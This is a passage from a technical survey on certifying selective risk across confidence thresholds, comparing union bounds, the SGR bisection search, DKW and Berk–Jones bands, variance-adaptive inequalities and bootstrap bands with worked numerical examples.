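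### What the correction costs

In the running example, t₃ has 18 errors in 600 accepted cases. A list of 100 thresholds raises the bound there from 4.4% to 6.0%, because the level at each threshold is now 0.05/100 = 0.0005. If the true risk were 6%, the probability of 18 or fewer errors would be 0.00053, so the bound is slightly higher, at 6.02%.

| Thresholds on the list, K | Level at each | Bound at t₃ | Fewest error-free cases that certify 5% |
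|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.42% | 59 |
| 5 | 1% | 5.04% | 90 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 5.52% | 117 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 6.02% | 149 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 6.68% | 194 |

The band widens with the logarithm of K. Going from 1 threshold to 5 adds 0.6 points to the band at t₃, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about the same. Adding thresholds to a grid of 100 therefore widens the band fairly little, but a user who needs only five can get a band that is a good deal narrower.

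The last column comes from the pointwise formula for an error-free sample, with δ/K in place of δ. Certifying a target α with no errors takes

m ≥ ln(K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

One error raises the number of accepted cases required from 59 to 93 with one threshold, and from 149 to 196 with 100 thresholds. A system that answers only a quarter of its cases therefore needs about four times as many calibration cases in total.

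The simpler Hoeffding bound requires far more error-free cases. Zhou and Wang compare the two bounds at a level of 0.0005, the same as in the row for K = 100. For a 5% target, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1,520 error-free cases instead of 149. For a 10% target, it needs 380 instead of 73. With their 200 calibration cases, the Hoeffding bound could not certify either target, even for a perfect detector.

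### How many thresholds, and where

For the five thresholds of the example, the choice of list makes the difference between certifying t₃ at 5% and not certifying it:

| Threshold | Errors / accepted | Pointwise bound | K = 5, equal shares | K = 5, unequal shares | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 2/200 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| t₂ | 8/400 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| t₃ | 18/600 | 4.4% | 5.04% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
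| t₄ | 40/800 | 6.5% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| t₅ | 80/1,000 | 9.6% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 11.2% |

With five equal shares, t₃ misses the target by 0.04 points, so the user has to use t₂, which gives 40% coverage. With 100 thresholds, none of the five meets the target.

The shares of δ can be unequal, as long as they add up to at most δ and the user sets them before seeing the labels. The column for unequal shares uses 0.02 for t₃, 0.015 for t₂ and 0.005 for each of the others, which is enough to certify t₃. This split would suit a user who expected, from an earlier batch of cases, to operate near t₃. But if a user sees 5.04% and then moves some of δ to t₃, the guarantee no longer holds, because the user chose the bound after seeing the data.

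Giving a few thresholds larger shares of δ loosens the bounds at the others only slightly. If five thresholds out of 100 split half of δ, the bound for 18 errors in 600 is 5.3% at those five and 6.2% at the other 95, compared with 6.0% under equal shares. Practical limits can also guide the shares. If the reviewers can handle at most half the cases, thresholds with less than 50% coverage are unusable and need no share of δ.

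*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) allows unequal shares in this way for a system that judges whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Its main certificate replaces the exact binomial bound with a normal approximation, which is valid only in the limit of large samples. At the strict end of the curve, the approximate bound is much too low. At t₁ with K = 100, it is 3.3%, compared with an exact bound of 5.9%, and it is zero for any accepted set without errors, however small the set.

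Removing useless thresholds from a long list helps less than one might expect. Suppose the list accepts 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000 cases. The 14 thresholds that accept fewer than 149 cases can never certify 5%, but dropping them lowers the bound at t₃ only from 6.02% to 5.97%. Wider spacing saves more. The question is then what happens between two neighbouring thresholds on the list, a stricter one a and a more lenient one b. Every error that the system makes at a threshold t between them would also occur at b, so R(t)φ(t) ≤ R(b)φ(b), and therefore

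R(t) ≤ R(b) × φ(b)/φ(a)

The user can estimate the two coverages closely from unlabelled cases. Between t₂ and t₃ the coverage ratio is about 1.5, which raises the bound from 5.04% to 7.6%, too high to be useful. If each threshold accepts 10% more cases than the one before, the bound at an intermediate threshold is at most a tenth higher than at its more lenient neighbour. Equal steps in the number of accepted cases would put thresholds closer together than necessary at high coverage, because the bound depends on the ratio. With steps of 10%, 21 thresholds cover the range from 150 to 1,000 accepted cases, and the bound for 18 errors in 600 is 5.5%. With this grid, the user may have to accept about 9% fewer cases than at the best intermediate threshold.

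### A grid of ranks

Before running the system, the user may not know how many cases a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 will accept. If most scores are between 0.98 and 1, nearly all the thresholds on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1 are useless. The user can instead fix the numbers of accepted cases, for example the 150, 165 and 182 most confident, and use the calibration scores to set the thresholds.

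The band is valid even though its thresholds depend on the calibration data. Suppose no two scores tie, and let s be the score of case m + 1 in order of confidence. The system will answer future cases with a score above s. Given s, the m calibration cases above it are independent draws from the population of cases that score above s, so their error count is binomial with m trials and error probability R(s). The Clopper–Pearson bound therefore fails with probability at most δ/K for every s. Summing over the K ranks, the probability that any bound fails is at most δ.

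The argument sets the threshold at the score of the next case, just outside the accepted set. If the threshold were the score of the last accepted case, that case would always lie exactly on it and would not be a random draw from the accepted population. On a falling curve the bound would still hold, because the borderline case is more likely to be wrong than the cases above it. If the borderline case is less likely to be wrong, the bound can fail more often than its stated level, by a factor of at most 1/(1 − R), where R is the risk. At a risk of 5%, a stated failure probability of 0.0005 could rise to at most about 0.00053.

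One way to handle ties is to give every case a random number before seeing the labels and use it to break ties, in both calibration and operation. Rounded scores can make the grid easier to choose. Jev, one of the models audited in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), chooses among options and returns a probability for each, rounded to two decimals. There are then at most 101 possible thresholds, so a fixed list can contain all of them, and the band is practically as narrow as with K = 100.

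With unrounded scores, a user can still cover every threshold by putting all n ranks on the list and computing each bound at level δ/n. Zhou and Wang do this with 200 cases and δ = 0.1. For a simulated detector with an overall error rate of 10%, the average coverage certified with the exact bound was 0.8% at a 5% target, 54.5% at a 10% target and 98.7% at a 20% target. The method allows up to 10% of runs to exceed their target, but none of the 2,700 simulated runs with a corrected bound did, partly because many runs certified nothing and so could not exceed it.

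*Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) instead scans all the calibration scores with uncorrected bounds, so it claims no simultaneous guarantee and reports only results on held-out data.

### SGR, a search by bisection

Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a way to search all the ranks without dividing δ by n. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), looks at only about log₂ n of them:

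1. Sort the n calibration cases by confidence. At the start, the search range is the whole list.
2. Set the threshold to the score of the case in the middle of the range, and count the accepted cases and the errors.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound at level δ/⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. If the bound is below the target, continue in the less confident half of the range, which means more coverage. Otherwise continue in the more confident half.
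5. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, return the last threshold visited and its bound.

With n = 1,000 there are ten rounds, each at a level of 0.005. Suppose that in the running example every twentieth case between ranks 400 and 600 is an error. The search starts with 500 accepted cases, of which 13 are errors. The bound is 5.04%, so this rank fails. The search then tries 250 accepted cases, which passes. The remaining eight ranks also pass as they approach 500 from below. SGR returns 499 accepted cases with 12 errors and a bound of 4.8%.

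On this jagged curve, the search misses a better answer, because accepting 559 cases with 15 errors would also pass, with a bound just under 5%. The last threshold visited may have failed, so the user should compare the returned bound with the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used about 5,000 calibration cases and reported 78% coverage at a 1% target, with a bound of 0.99% and an error rate of 0.92% on fresh data. In all 38 results they report, the error rate on fresh data was below the bound. This is weak evidence for the guarantee, because 38 independent runs would all succeed about two times in three even if the true failure probability were ten times the stated 0.001.

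The reported bounds also don't match the formula. At a 1% target, the classifier got 31 of roughly 3,900 accepted calibration cases wrong, or 0.79%. The Clopper–Pearson bound at level 0.001/13 is then about 1.5%, and even an ordinary 95% bound would be 1.1%. The paper's best-known result has the same problem. It is a 2% error on ImageNet with almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label is among the network's top five guesses, but the formula gives about 2.3%. The coverage figures therefore understate how much coverage has to be given up to get the guarantee.

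### Does the union bound cover the search?

Geifman and El-Yaniv claim that all the bounds computed during the search hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof treats the threshold in each round as fixed, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound at level δ/⌈log₂ n⌉, and adds up the failure probabilities over the rounds. This is correct in the first round, because the rank depends only on n. But in the second round of the example, the search moves to 750 accepted cases if the 500 most confident pass and to 250 if they fail, so the rank depends on the errors. Round i can land on any of 2^(i−1) ranks.

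The bound in the second round therefore fails with probability

P(pass at 500 and the bound at 750 is too low) + P(fail at 500 and the bound at 250 is too low)

The proof needs the sum to be at most δ/10, but each term is at most δ/10, which only bounds the sum by 2δ/10. The first term can be close to δ/10 because an unusually low count at 750 tends to come with a low count at 500, and hence with a pass. The second term can then take the sum above δ/10. The proof has a gap because the union bound covers ten thresholds chosen in advance, while these thresholds depend on the data.

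If population risk never rises as the threshold goes up, a different argument preserves the part of the guarantee that users care about most, the protection against false certificates. When the search fails a rank whose true risk meets the target, it moves only to stricter ranks, which also meet the target, so it can no longer issue a false certificate. The search can therefore issue its first false certificate only if it has so far passed every tested rank that meets the target and failed every tested rank that doesn't. These decisions follow a single path towards the rank where the true risk crosses the target. That rank's location depends on the calibration scores but not on the errors, and the path has at most ten ranks, so allowing an error probability of δ/10 at each rank is enough.

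This argument justifies the target, but not the bound that SGR returns when that bound is lower than the target. It also fails if the curve rises in places, as some real curves do.

There seems to be no published criticism of the proof. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses SGR unchanged to decide when to trust a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra, and repeats the guarantee. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the algorithm as a scan through candidate thresholds, with the same guarantee. Brom describes SGR as a union bound over a binary search and does not object to it. Mohammad and colleagues' version runs over a predetermined list, which removes the difficulty, but they present it as SGR rather than as a correction.

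Any search over the ranks, including bisection, is valid if every bound is computed at level δ/n, because all n bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 1,000, though, the bound at t₃ rises to 6.7%, and no rank in the example meets a 5% target. A short fixed list is usually a better fix. If ten ranks are chosen in advance, such as 300, 350 and so on up to 750 accepted cases, each bound is computed at level 0.005, the same as in the ten rounds of SGR. In the example, the largest accepted set that this list certifies at 5% has 450 cases and 10 errors. SGR returned 49 more cases, but the fixed list has a complete proof that does not require the curve to fall.

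## Building a band over every threshold with uniform concentration inequalities

A fixed grid gives bounds only at the thresholds on its list. A uniform concentration inequality covers every threshold because it bounds the largest gap between a curve estimated from a sample and the population curve. The user can then set the threshold at any value, including one between two observed scores. The band is easy to compute, but in the running example it is much looser than the grid's bounds.

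### The DKW inequality

The distribution function F(x) of a random quantity is the probability that the quantity is at most x. Its empirical version F̂(x) is the share of n independent draws that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far F̂ can rise above F at any point:

P(F̂(x) − F(x) > ε for some x) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The same limit applies to gaps in the other direction, so a band covering both sides fails with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The inequality holds for every distribution, with or without ties. Setting the one-sided limit equal to δ gives the margin

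ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved an inequality of this form in 1956, and Massart found the best possible constant in front of the exponential in 1990. His one-sided version required a mild condition, which any failure probability up to one half satisfies. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removed the condition. An exact calculation for a given n, as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gives a narrower band, but only by about 0.02 percentage points with 1,000 cases.

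### Selective risk as a ratio of two tail functions

Selective risk is a ratio of two quantities that the inequality covers, though it is not itself a distribution function. The denominator, P(score ≥ t), is a tail function, the probability that a quantity is at least a given value. The numerator, P(error and score ≥ t), becomes a tail function too if every correct answer gets an artificial score below all thresholds, because then only errors can score t or higher. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this approach with selective classification. They bound the numerator from above and the denominator from below, then divide.

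Each of the two bounds gets half the failure probability, so ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold with m/n > ε then satisfies

R(t) ≤ (k/n + ε) / (m/n − ε)

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Thresholds that accept fewer than 43 cases get no bound at all. For the five thresholds of the running example, the calculation gives:

| Threshold | Errors as a share of all cases, k/n | Upper limit | Empirical coverage, m/n | Lower limit | Bound on selective risk |
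|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0.2% | 4.5% | 20% | 15.7% | 28.6% |
| t₂ | 0.8% | 5.1% | 40% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| t₃ | 1.8% | 6.1% | 60% | 55.7% | 10.9% |
| t₄ | 4.0% | 8.3% | 80% | 75.7% | 11.0% |
| t₅ | 8.0% | 12.3% | 100% | 95.7% | 12.8% |

All five bounds are far above the 5% target, and even the lowest, 10.9%, exceeds the system's error rate when it answers everything. The pointwise Clopper–Pearson bound certified t₃ with 1,000 calibration cases, but the ratio bound would need about 14,100 at the same error rate and coverage.

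The division widens the band most at low coverage. At t₁ the system made two errors in 200 answers, but the upper limit on errors is 4.5% of all cases. Dividing that by a coverage of at most 20% gives a large upper limit on risk, whatever the error count.

The same two bands also ensure that the true coverage at t₃ is at least 55.7% whenever the risk bound holds, without increasing the failure probability. A user who also wants an upper limit on coverage, for example to guarantee reviewers a minimum number of cases, needs a third one-sided band. Splitting δ three ways raises ε only from 4.3 to 4.5 points.

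Statisticians have long drawn bands for ROC curves, which plot a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. Zhou (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, builds them from bands for distribution functions, since both rates can be computed from the distribution functions of the classifier's scores. Zheng, Yang and Song (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Classification Performance*, note that most earlier work covered only summaries such as the area under the curve, and that resampling bands often lack a coverage guarantee and can be too narrow.

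### Covering every threshold is not what makes the bound loose

For a single tail function, the one-sided DKW margin for all thresholds together has the same formula as Hoeffding's margin at one threshold fixed beforehand, so covering every threshold adds no width beyond Hoeffding's. A user who fixed t₃ in advance and applied Hoeffding's inequality to the numerator and the denominator would also get 10.9%.

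Sarkar and Kuchibhotla use a band with a margin of 4.3 points. This is wider than the 3.9-point margin for a single level only because their band is two-sided. A one-sided band also has a margin of 3.9 points.

This is because Hoeffding's inequality is already conservative at a single threshold. Suppose the true coverage at a threshold is 50%. With 1,000 cases, the empirical coverage has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a margin of 3.9 points is about 2.4 standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding it is roughly 0.7% rather than the stated 5%. The chance that the gap exceeds 3.9 points somewhere along the whole curve is very nearly 5%, so covering all thresholds uses up the slack that Hoeffding's inequality leaves at one.

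Reeve's proof shows the same thing from another side. For a chosen number λ > 0, he defines

M(x) = (1 + λ)^(−n) × (1 + λ/F(x))^(nF̂(x))

This quantity averages 1 at every x and is large when F̂(x) is well above F(x). By Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches 1/δ at a single x is at most δ. M is also a martingale from right to left along the curve, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. Doob's maximal inequality therefore gives the same limit of δ for the probability that M reaches 1/δ anywhere on the curve.

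### Where the looseness comes from

The DKW margin has to be wide enough for the middle of a distribution, where the empirical share varies most. Errors are rare, so their share varies much less. If the true share of errors at t₃ were 1.8% of all cases, the empirical share would have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, about a tenth of the 4.3-point margin. An exact binomial upper bound on the same share at a single threshold, at level 0.025, would be 2.8%, compared with 6.1% from DKW.

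Dividing by the coverage c then multiplies the excess by 1/c, so a margin of 4.3 points on the share of all cases becomes 7.2 points of selective risk at 60% coverage and 21.5 points at 20%. A bound computed only from the accepted cases has a margin that grows more slowly as c falls, like 1/√c, because there are nc of those cases. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the accepted cases at one fixed threshold gives 8.0% at t₃ and 9.7% at t₁.

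*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* derives the same two rates for a finite grid. If c is the lowest coverage the user allows, a ratio bound that uses only the range of the loss loosens like 1/c, and one that uses the observed variance loosens like 1/√c. The paper gives a distribution on which the range-only construction cannot do better than 1/c, but leaves open what other constructions could achieve. On ImageNet, the variance-based margins were about ten times narrower than a valid baseline's, except at the highest coverage, where they tied. On ADE20K, a data set for labelling the parts of a scene, a simpler Hoeffding bound did better.

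One part of the loss is avoidable. Instead of errors and accepted cases, the user can bound errors and correct answers. Write E for the probability that the system answers wrongly and C for the probability that it answers correctly. Then R = E/(E + C), which rises with E and falls with C. The upper limit on E is k/n + ε and the lower limit on C is (m − k)/n − ε. The two margins cancel in the sum, so

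R(t) ≤ (k/n + ε) / (m/n)

This is the bound the ratio would give if the empirical coverage were known to be exact. It holds with the same probability as the original bound and is always lower. It gives 10.2% instead of 10.9% at t₃, and 22.5% instead of 28.6% at t₁.

For a fixed target α, the bound certifies every threshold with k + nε ≤ αm. At a 5% target, a threshold with no errors needs 859 accepted cases to be certified. Under the Clopper–Pearson bound it needs only 194, even with 1,000 candidate thresholds.

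### Losses that are not simply right or wrong

A user may want to score a wrong answer between 0 and 1 according to the harm it does. The numerator is then an average loss instead of a probability, so the DKW inequality doesn't apply directly. Nguyen and colleagues extend it to any loss between 0 and 1 that is monotone in the threshold. A graded loss that counts only when the system answers has this property, because raising the threshold can only remove the loss.

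The price is a factor e in front of the exponential. For an average loss L(t) and its empirical version L̂(t), with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(t) ≤ L̂(t) + √(ln(e/δ)/(2n)) for every t

The bound in their first theorem is printed as exp(−2λ²), without the factor e. But the next sentence mentions "the prefactor e", the corollary contains ln(e/δ), and the more general theorem that implies the first has e·exp(−2x²). Their argument therefore supports the version with e.

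The factor comes from an averaging argument. We assign each case a random number between 0 and 1, and count the case at threshold t if its loss there is at least that number. Each case then counts as 0 or 1 and changes only once as t moves, so the ordinary inequality applies. Averaging over the random numbers recovers the original losses, and it can't increase the expected value of any convex function of the largest gap. Converting this back into a probability bound adds at most a factor of e.

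The ratio bound needs the extra term only in its numerator, because the system still either answers or doesn't. If the accepted cases at t₃ had a total loss of 18, the first version of the bound would be 11.9%, against 10.9% for 18 plain errors. The extension therefore loosens the bound only slightly, but the original looseness remains. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the margin stays the same even if every case has the same loss, when the true gap would be zero. In their image-labelling experiment, with 500 calibration images and δ = 0.1, the formula adds 5.7 points to the false negative rate at every threshold. They found it valid at every sample size but "extremely conservative", and preferred bands obtained by resampling, which the next section covers.

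Other losses are only nearly monotone. One in the same experiment is the share of wrong labels among those the system lists for an image, which usually rises as the system lists more labels but falls whenever the next label is right. Nguyen and colleagues replace each image's loss with its running maximum, the highest value it has reached so far as the threshold moves in one direction. The running maximum is monotone and never below the loss, so an upper band for its average is also an upper band for the original risk.

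The running maximum can be very loose for an individual image. If the first label is wrong and the next four are right, the share of wrong labels falls from 100% to 20% while the running maximum stays at 100%. To reduce this looseness, they first average the loss over small batches of images, then take running maxima of the batch averages, which fluctuate less. But each batch then counts as one observation, so 1,000 cases in batches of ten give a sample of only 100. With δ = 0.05, this raises the margin in the formula from 4.5 to 14.1 points, so batching makes sense mainly with methods that account for the smaller variance of the batch averages.

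Running maxima don't help with selective risk itself, even when it is written as the single average loss that Angelopoulos uses for a fixed target α. That loss is α for a case handed to a person, so a running maximum that starts at the strictest threshold starts at α and never falls below it. If it starts at the most lenient threshold, every wrong answer keeps its loss of 1, so the average is at least the error rate at full coverage. The method could certify a threshold only if the system already met the target without handing over any cases.

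### Bands that are narrower where errors are rare

A band doesn't need the same width everywhere. Berk and Jones proposed a test in 1979 that measures the gap between an observed share a and a true probability b by

K(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, accounts for how much shares near a typically vary. In 1995 Owen turned the test into a band that contains, at each x, every probability b for which nK(F̂(x), b) is at most a constant κ. The largest value of nK along the curve has the same distribution for every continuous F, so the user can find κ by simulating uniform random numbers. If the distribution has ties, the band is still valid but somewhat conservative, which matters here because the artificial score for correct answers produces a very large tie.

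With κ = 6, a round figure for n = 1,000, the upper limit of the Berk–Jones band is 5.5 points above an observed share of 50%, 1.9 points above a share of 1.8%, and 0.6 points above a share of zero. The two-sided DKW margin at δ = 0.05 is 4.3 points at every share. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) compares the two kinds of band on models chosen after seeing the data and finds the same pattern, with the Berk–Jones band tighter at both ends and slightly wider in the middle.

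In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) certify predictors by putting a Berk–Jones band around the distribution function of one fixed predictor's loss, not around the risk-coverage curve. The band gives bounds on the average loss, its 90th percentile and the average of the worst tenth of cases, all valid together. To compare several predictors or thresholds, they divide δ among them. When the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, its distribution function has one unknown value, the error rate, so the band adds nothing to a binomial bound. For the risk-coverage curve, Berk–Jones bands have to go around the tail functions of the score.

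They also adapt the test to the part of the distribution that matters to the user. The standard statistic measures the most significant deviation anywhere, while their truncated version covers only a range chosen in advance, so the band can be tighter there. A user of a risk-coverage curve who will never accept less than 40% coverage could do the same.

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) uses another design for hyperparameter search results, a band that is equally likely to miss the true value at every observed point. This band is also much narrower than the flat band at the extremes. *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) refines the Berk–Jones band to combine its short intervals at the ends with the flat band's width in the middle. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla recommend that refinement when DKW's simplicity is not essential.

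### Margins proportional to the standard deviation

Relative-deviation bounds reach a similar shape with formulas instead of simulation. Their margin at each point is proportional to the standard deviation there. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that, except very close to the ends, all gaps satisfy

|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ √(Δ F(x)(1 − F(x)))

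with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−cnΔ), provided Δ is at least a constant times (ln ln n)/n.

With this shape, a band must be wider to cover every threshold than to cover just one. The proof cuts the curve into slices, on which F falls from 1/2 to 1/4, then from 1/4 to 1/8, and so on. The standard deviation changes little within a slice, so one margin works for the whole slice. The proof needs about log₂ n slices, or ten for n = 1,000, and a union bound over them adds a term of order ln ln n. Bartl and Mendelson also prove that no band of this shape can avoid this term. The value of ln ln n grows slowly, from 1.9 at a thousand cases to 2.6 at a million.

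Their constants are unspecified, so a user can't compute a certificate from the theorem. Reeve gives explicit versions. One of them covers only part of the curve and has no ln ln n term. Its margin is flat but depends on the largest variance in that part. This suits the numerator of selective risk, because the share of cases that the system answers wrongly at any threshold can't exceed its error rate at full coverage. In the running example, the user could divide δ as follows:

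1. Spend 0.005 on a Clopper–Pearson bound for the error rate at full coverage, which gives 10.5%.
2. Spend 0.02 on Reeve's local bound for the share of wrong answers. Since that share is at most 10.5% at every threshold, the margin is 2.6 points instead of 4.3.
3. Spend 0.025 on the ordinary DKW bound for the share of correct answers.

The bound on selective risk is then 7.6% at t₃ and 15.3% at t₁.

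Reeve's variance-adaptive version covers the whole curve, with a slice ratio β that the user sets beforehand. With β = 1.05 and a failure probability of 0.025, the margin on the share of wrong answers is 2.7 points at t₃ and 1.6 points at t₁. The margin would be 7.1 points for a share near 60%, so the flat DKW margin is still better for correct answers. Combining the two gives 7.7% at t₃ and 10.6% at t₁.

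These are large improvements on the simple ratio's 10.9% and 28.6%, but a cruder method does better. Computing Clopper–Pearson bounds at level δ/1,000 for each of the 1,000 ranks gives 6.7% at t₃ and 7.1% at t₁. This method uses the exact binomial distribution and does not divide by an estimated coverage.

The advantage of the formulas with slices over a union bound grows with the sample size. For one tail function at level 0.025 and n = 1,000, the term that sets the squared margin is 10.3 in Reeve's version with β = 1.05 and 10.6 for a union bound over every rank. At n = 1,000,000, the terms are 11.1 and 17.5. A user with a few thousand labelled cases has little reason to prefer a uniform inequality to a union bound over ranks, except that the inequality is simpler to compute.

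### What a confidence sequence bounds

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold together while data arrive one case at a time. That sounds like a band over thresholds, but in this literature it usually covers something else. The bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which Nguyen and colleagues use as their pointwise benchmark, works with a single threshold t. For each candidate risk p, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the losses are lower than p. After case j the capital is multiplied by

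1 − λ_j (ℓ_j(t) − p)

where ℓ_j(t) is the loss on that case and λ_j is a stake set from the earlier cases. If the true risk is p or more, the capital does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The bound is the smallest p at which it does. The word "ever" refers to the number of cases seen so far, so the guarantee covers all sample sizes at one threshold.

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares nine families of bounds and adds a separate correction across thresholds, either a union bound or tests in a fixed order. Among the methods that use no information from another domain, betting bounds with ordered tests were the tightest on all four data sets.

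One could instead sort the calibration cases by confidence and run the confidence sequence down the ranks, so that each step corresponds to a threshold. Given the scores, each case has its own probability of being wrong, and a suitable confidence sequence bounds the average of these probabilities over the m most confident calibration cases. This average can differ from the selective risk, which is the average over future cases with different scores.

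In the running example, the average error probability of the accepted calibration cases is close to the population risk. If the error rate were constant within each slice of 200 cases, the average for the 600 calibration cases accepted at t₃ would typically differ from the population risk by 0.07 points, while the sampling error in the empirical risk is 0.7 points. The difference matters more when the score is very good. If the score determined exactly which answers were wrong, the average error probability of the calibration cases would equal their empirical risk, and the sequence would not show how far the empirical risk was from the population risk.

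## Building a band by resampling the calibration data

Resampling uses the calibration data to estimate how far the empirical curve tends to be from the population curve. It simulates many curves, records the largest gap between each one and the empirical curve, and widens the empirical curve by a high quantile of those gaps. The DKW inequality, by contrast, allows for the worst distribution that could have produced the data. The simulated curves also reflect the overlap between the examples accepted at different thresholds, which a union bound ignores, so the band is usually narrower than a union bound's.

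Buja and Rolke describe the general method in *Calibration for Simultaneity*. A band can take infinitely many shapes, so they consider only one family of nested bands, such as the estimate plus s standard errors. For each simulated curve, the user finds the smallest s whose band contains it. Setting s to the 95th percentile of these values gives a band that contains about 95% of the simulated curves.

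### The Gaussian multiplier bootstrap

The error in the empirical risk at a threshold is an average of one contribution from each calibration case:

R̂(t) − R(t) = (1/n) Σ a_i(t)(error_i − R(t))/Ĉ(t)

Here a_i(t) is 1 if the system accepts case i and 0 otherwise, error_i is 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Ĉ(t) is the empirical coverage. The user doesn't know R(t), so the procedure uses R̂(t) instead. At t₃ in the running example, each accepted wrong answer contributes 0.97/0.6 = 1.62, each accepted right answer contributes −0.03/0.6 = −0.05, and each case that goes to a person contributes 0. These contributions add up to zero, and multiplying them by random weights makes their sum fluctuate again.

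Sesia and Svetnik use the method to choose a threshold for selecting low-risk cancer patients. For a fixed list of thresholds, the steps are:

1. Compute every case's contribution at every threshold, and the standard deviation of the contributions at each threshold.
2. Draw one random number per case from a standard normal distribution, and use the same numbers at all thresholds.
3. At each threshold, multiply the contributions by these numbers, add them up, and divide by √n times the standard deviation. This is a simulated gap in units of standard errors.
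4. Record the largest gap over all thresholds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and let q be the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded values.
6. Set the bound at each threshold to R̂(t) + q × (standard deviation)/√n.

When each answer is scored as right or wrong, the standard error in the last step is √(R̂(1 − R̂)/m). For the five thresholds of the example, q would converge to about 2.23 over many draws. A pointwise bound under the same normal approximation uses 1.64, and a union bound over five thresholds uses 2.33.

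| Threshold | Errors / accepted | Exact pointwise bound | Exact bound, union over five | Multiplier band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 2/200 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| t₂ | 8/400 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| t₃ | 18/600 | 4.4% | 5.04% | 4.55% |
| t₄ | 40/800 | 6.5% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| t₅ | 80/1,000 | 9.6% | 10.2% | 9.9% |

The multiplier band certifies t₃ at 5%, which the union bound narrowly fails to do. Most of the 0.49-point improvement comes from replacing the exact binomial distribution with a normal one. A union bound with the same normal approximation would give 4.62% at t₃, so the overlap between thresholds accounts for only 0.07 points. At t₁ the multiplier band is even lower than the exact pointwise bound, although it is meant to cover the risk at all thresholds simultaneously.

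The overlap matters more on a long list. In the simulated curves, the correlation between two thresholds with k₁ and k₂ errors is close to √(k₁/k₂). Thresholds that add only right answers are therefore almost perfectly correlated with their stricter neighbours and barely increase q. If the list contained all 801 thresholds that accept between 200 and 1,000 cases, q would be about 2.55 and the bound at t₃ about 4.8%. A union bound over the same list gives 5.7% with the normal approximation and 6.6% with exact binomial bounds.

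Buja and Rolke measure such savings by the number of independent intervals for which the union bound would need the same correction. Here that number is about nine, for 801 thresholds. In one of their examples, with 1,006 intervals, they report about 167. They give the pointwise level used to calculate that figure as both 0.02% and 0.06%, and 0.02% would give 500 instead.

In steps 3 and 6, Sesia and Svetnik replace the standard deviation with a 95% upper limit on it, so that a chance underestimate can't make the denominator in step 3 too small. This shifts width towards thresholds where the standard deviation is most uncertain, without widening the whole band. If every standard deviation were 10% larger, q would be smaller by the same factor and the bounds wouldn't change.

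### Risk resampling

Nguyen and colleagues resample the cases themselves instead of weighting them. Their method, risk resampling, applies to the average of a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold changes:

1. Compute the empirical loss curve L̂(t) from the n calibration cases.
2. Draw n cases at random from the calibration data, with replacement, and compute their loss curve.
3. Record how far the new curve falls below L̂ at its lowest point relative to it.
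4. Repeat many times and take the 1 − δ quantile of these gaps.
5. Add that quantile to L̂(t) at every threshold.

How far resampled curves fall below the calibration curve indicates how far the calibration curve may fall below the population curve. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the two gaps have the same limiting distribution as n grows. The proof assumes that the loss is monotone in the threshold, which keeps the family of loss functions simple enough for a central limit theorem to hold along the whole curve at once.

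The band has the same width everywhere, and in the limit it is the narrowest valid band of constant width. Selective risk is a ratio, so the user needs two such bands. In the running example, resampling the share of wrong answers with half of δ gives a margin of about 1.9 points, compared with 4.3 from the DKW inequality, because that share never exceeds about 8%. For the share of correct answers, resampling gives the same 4.3 points as DKW, because that share runs through the middle of the distribution, where DKW is already nearly exact. Combining the two bounds gives 6.5% at t₃ and 12.2% at t₁, so this method certifies nothing at 5%.

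The multiplier band works with the ratio directly and scales its width to the standard error at each threshold, so it avoids dividing a constant margin by a small coverage. Nguyen and colleagues mention bands of varying width but don't pursue them, partly because a limit on risk is easier to interpret than a parameter that sets a band's shape.

### Restricting the band to the useful part of the curve

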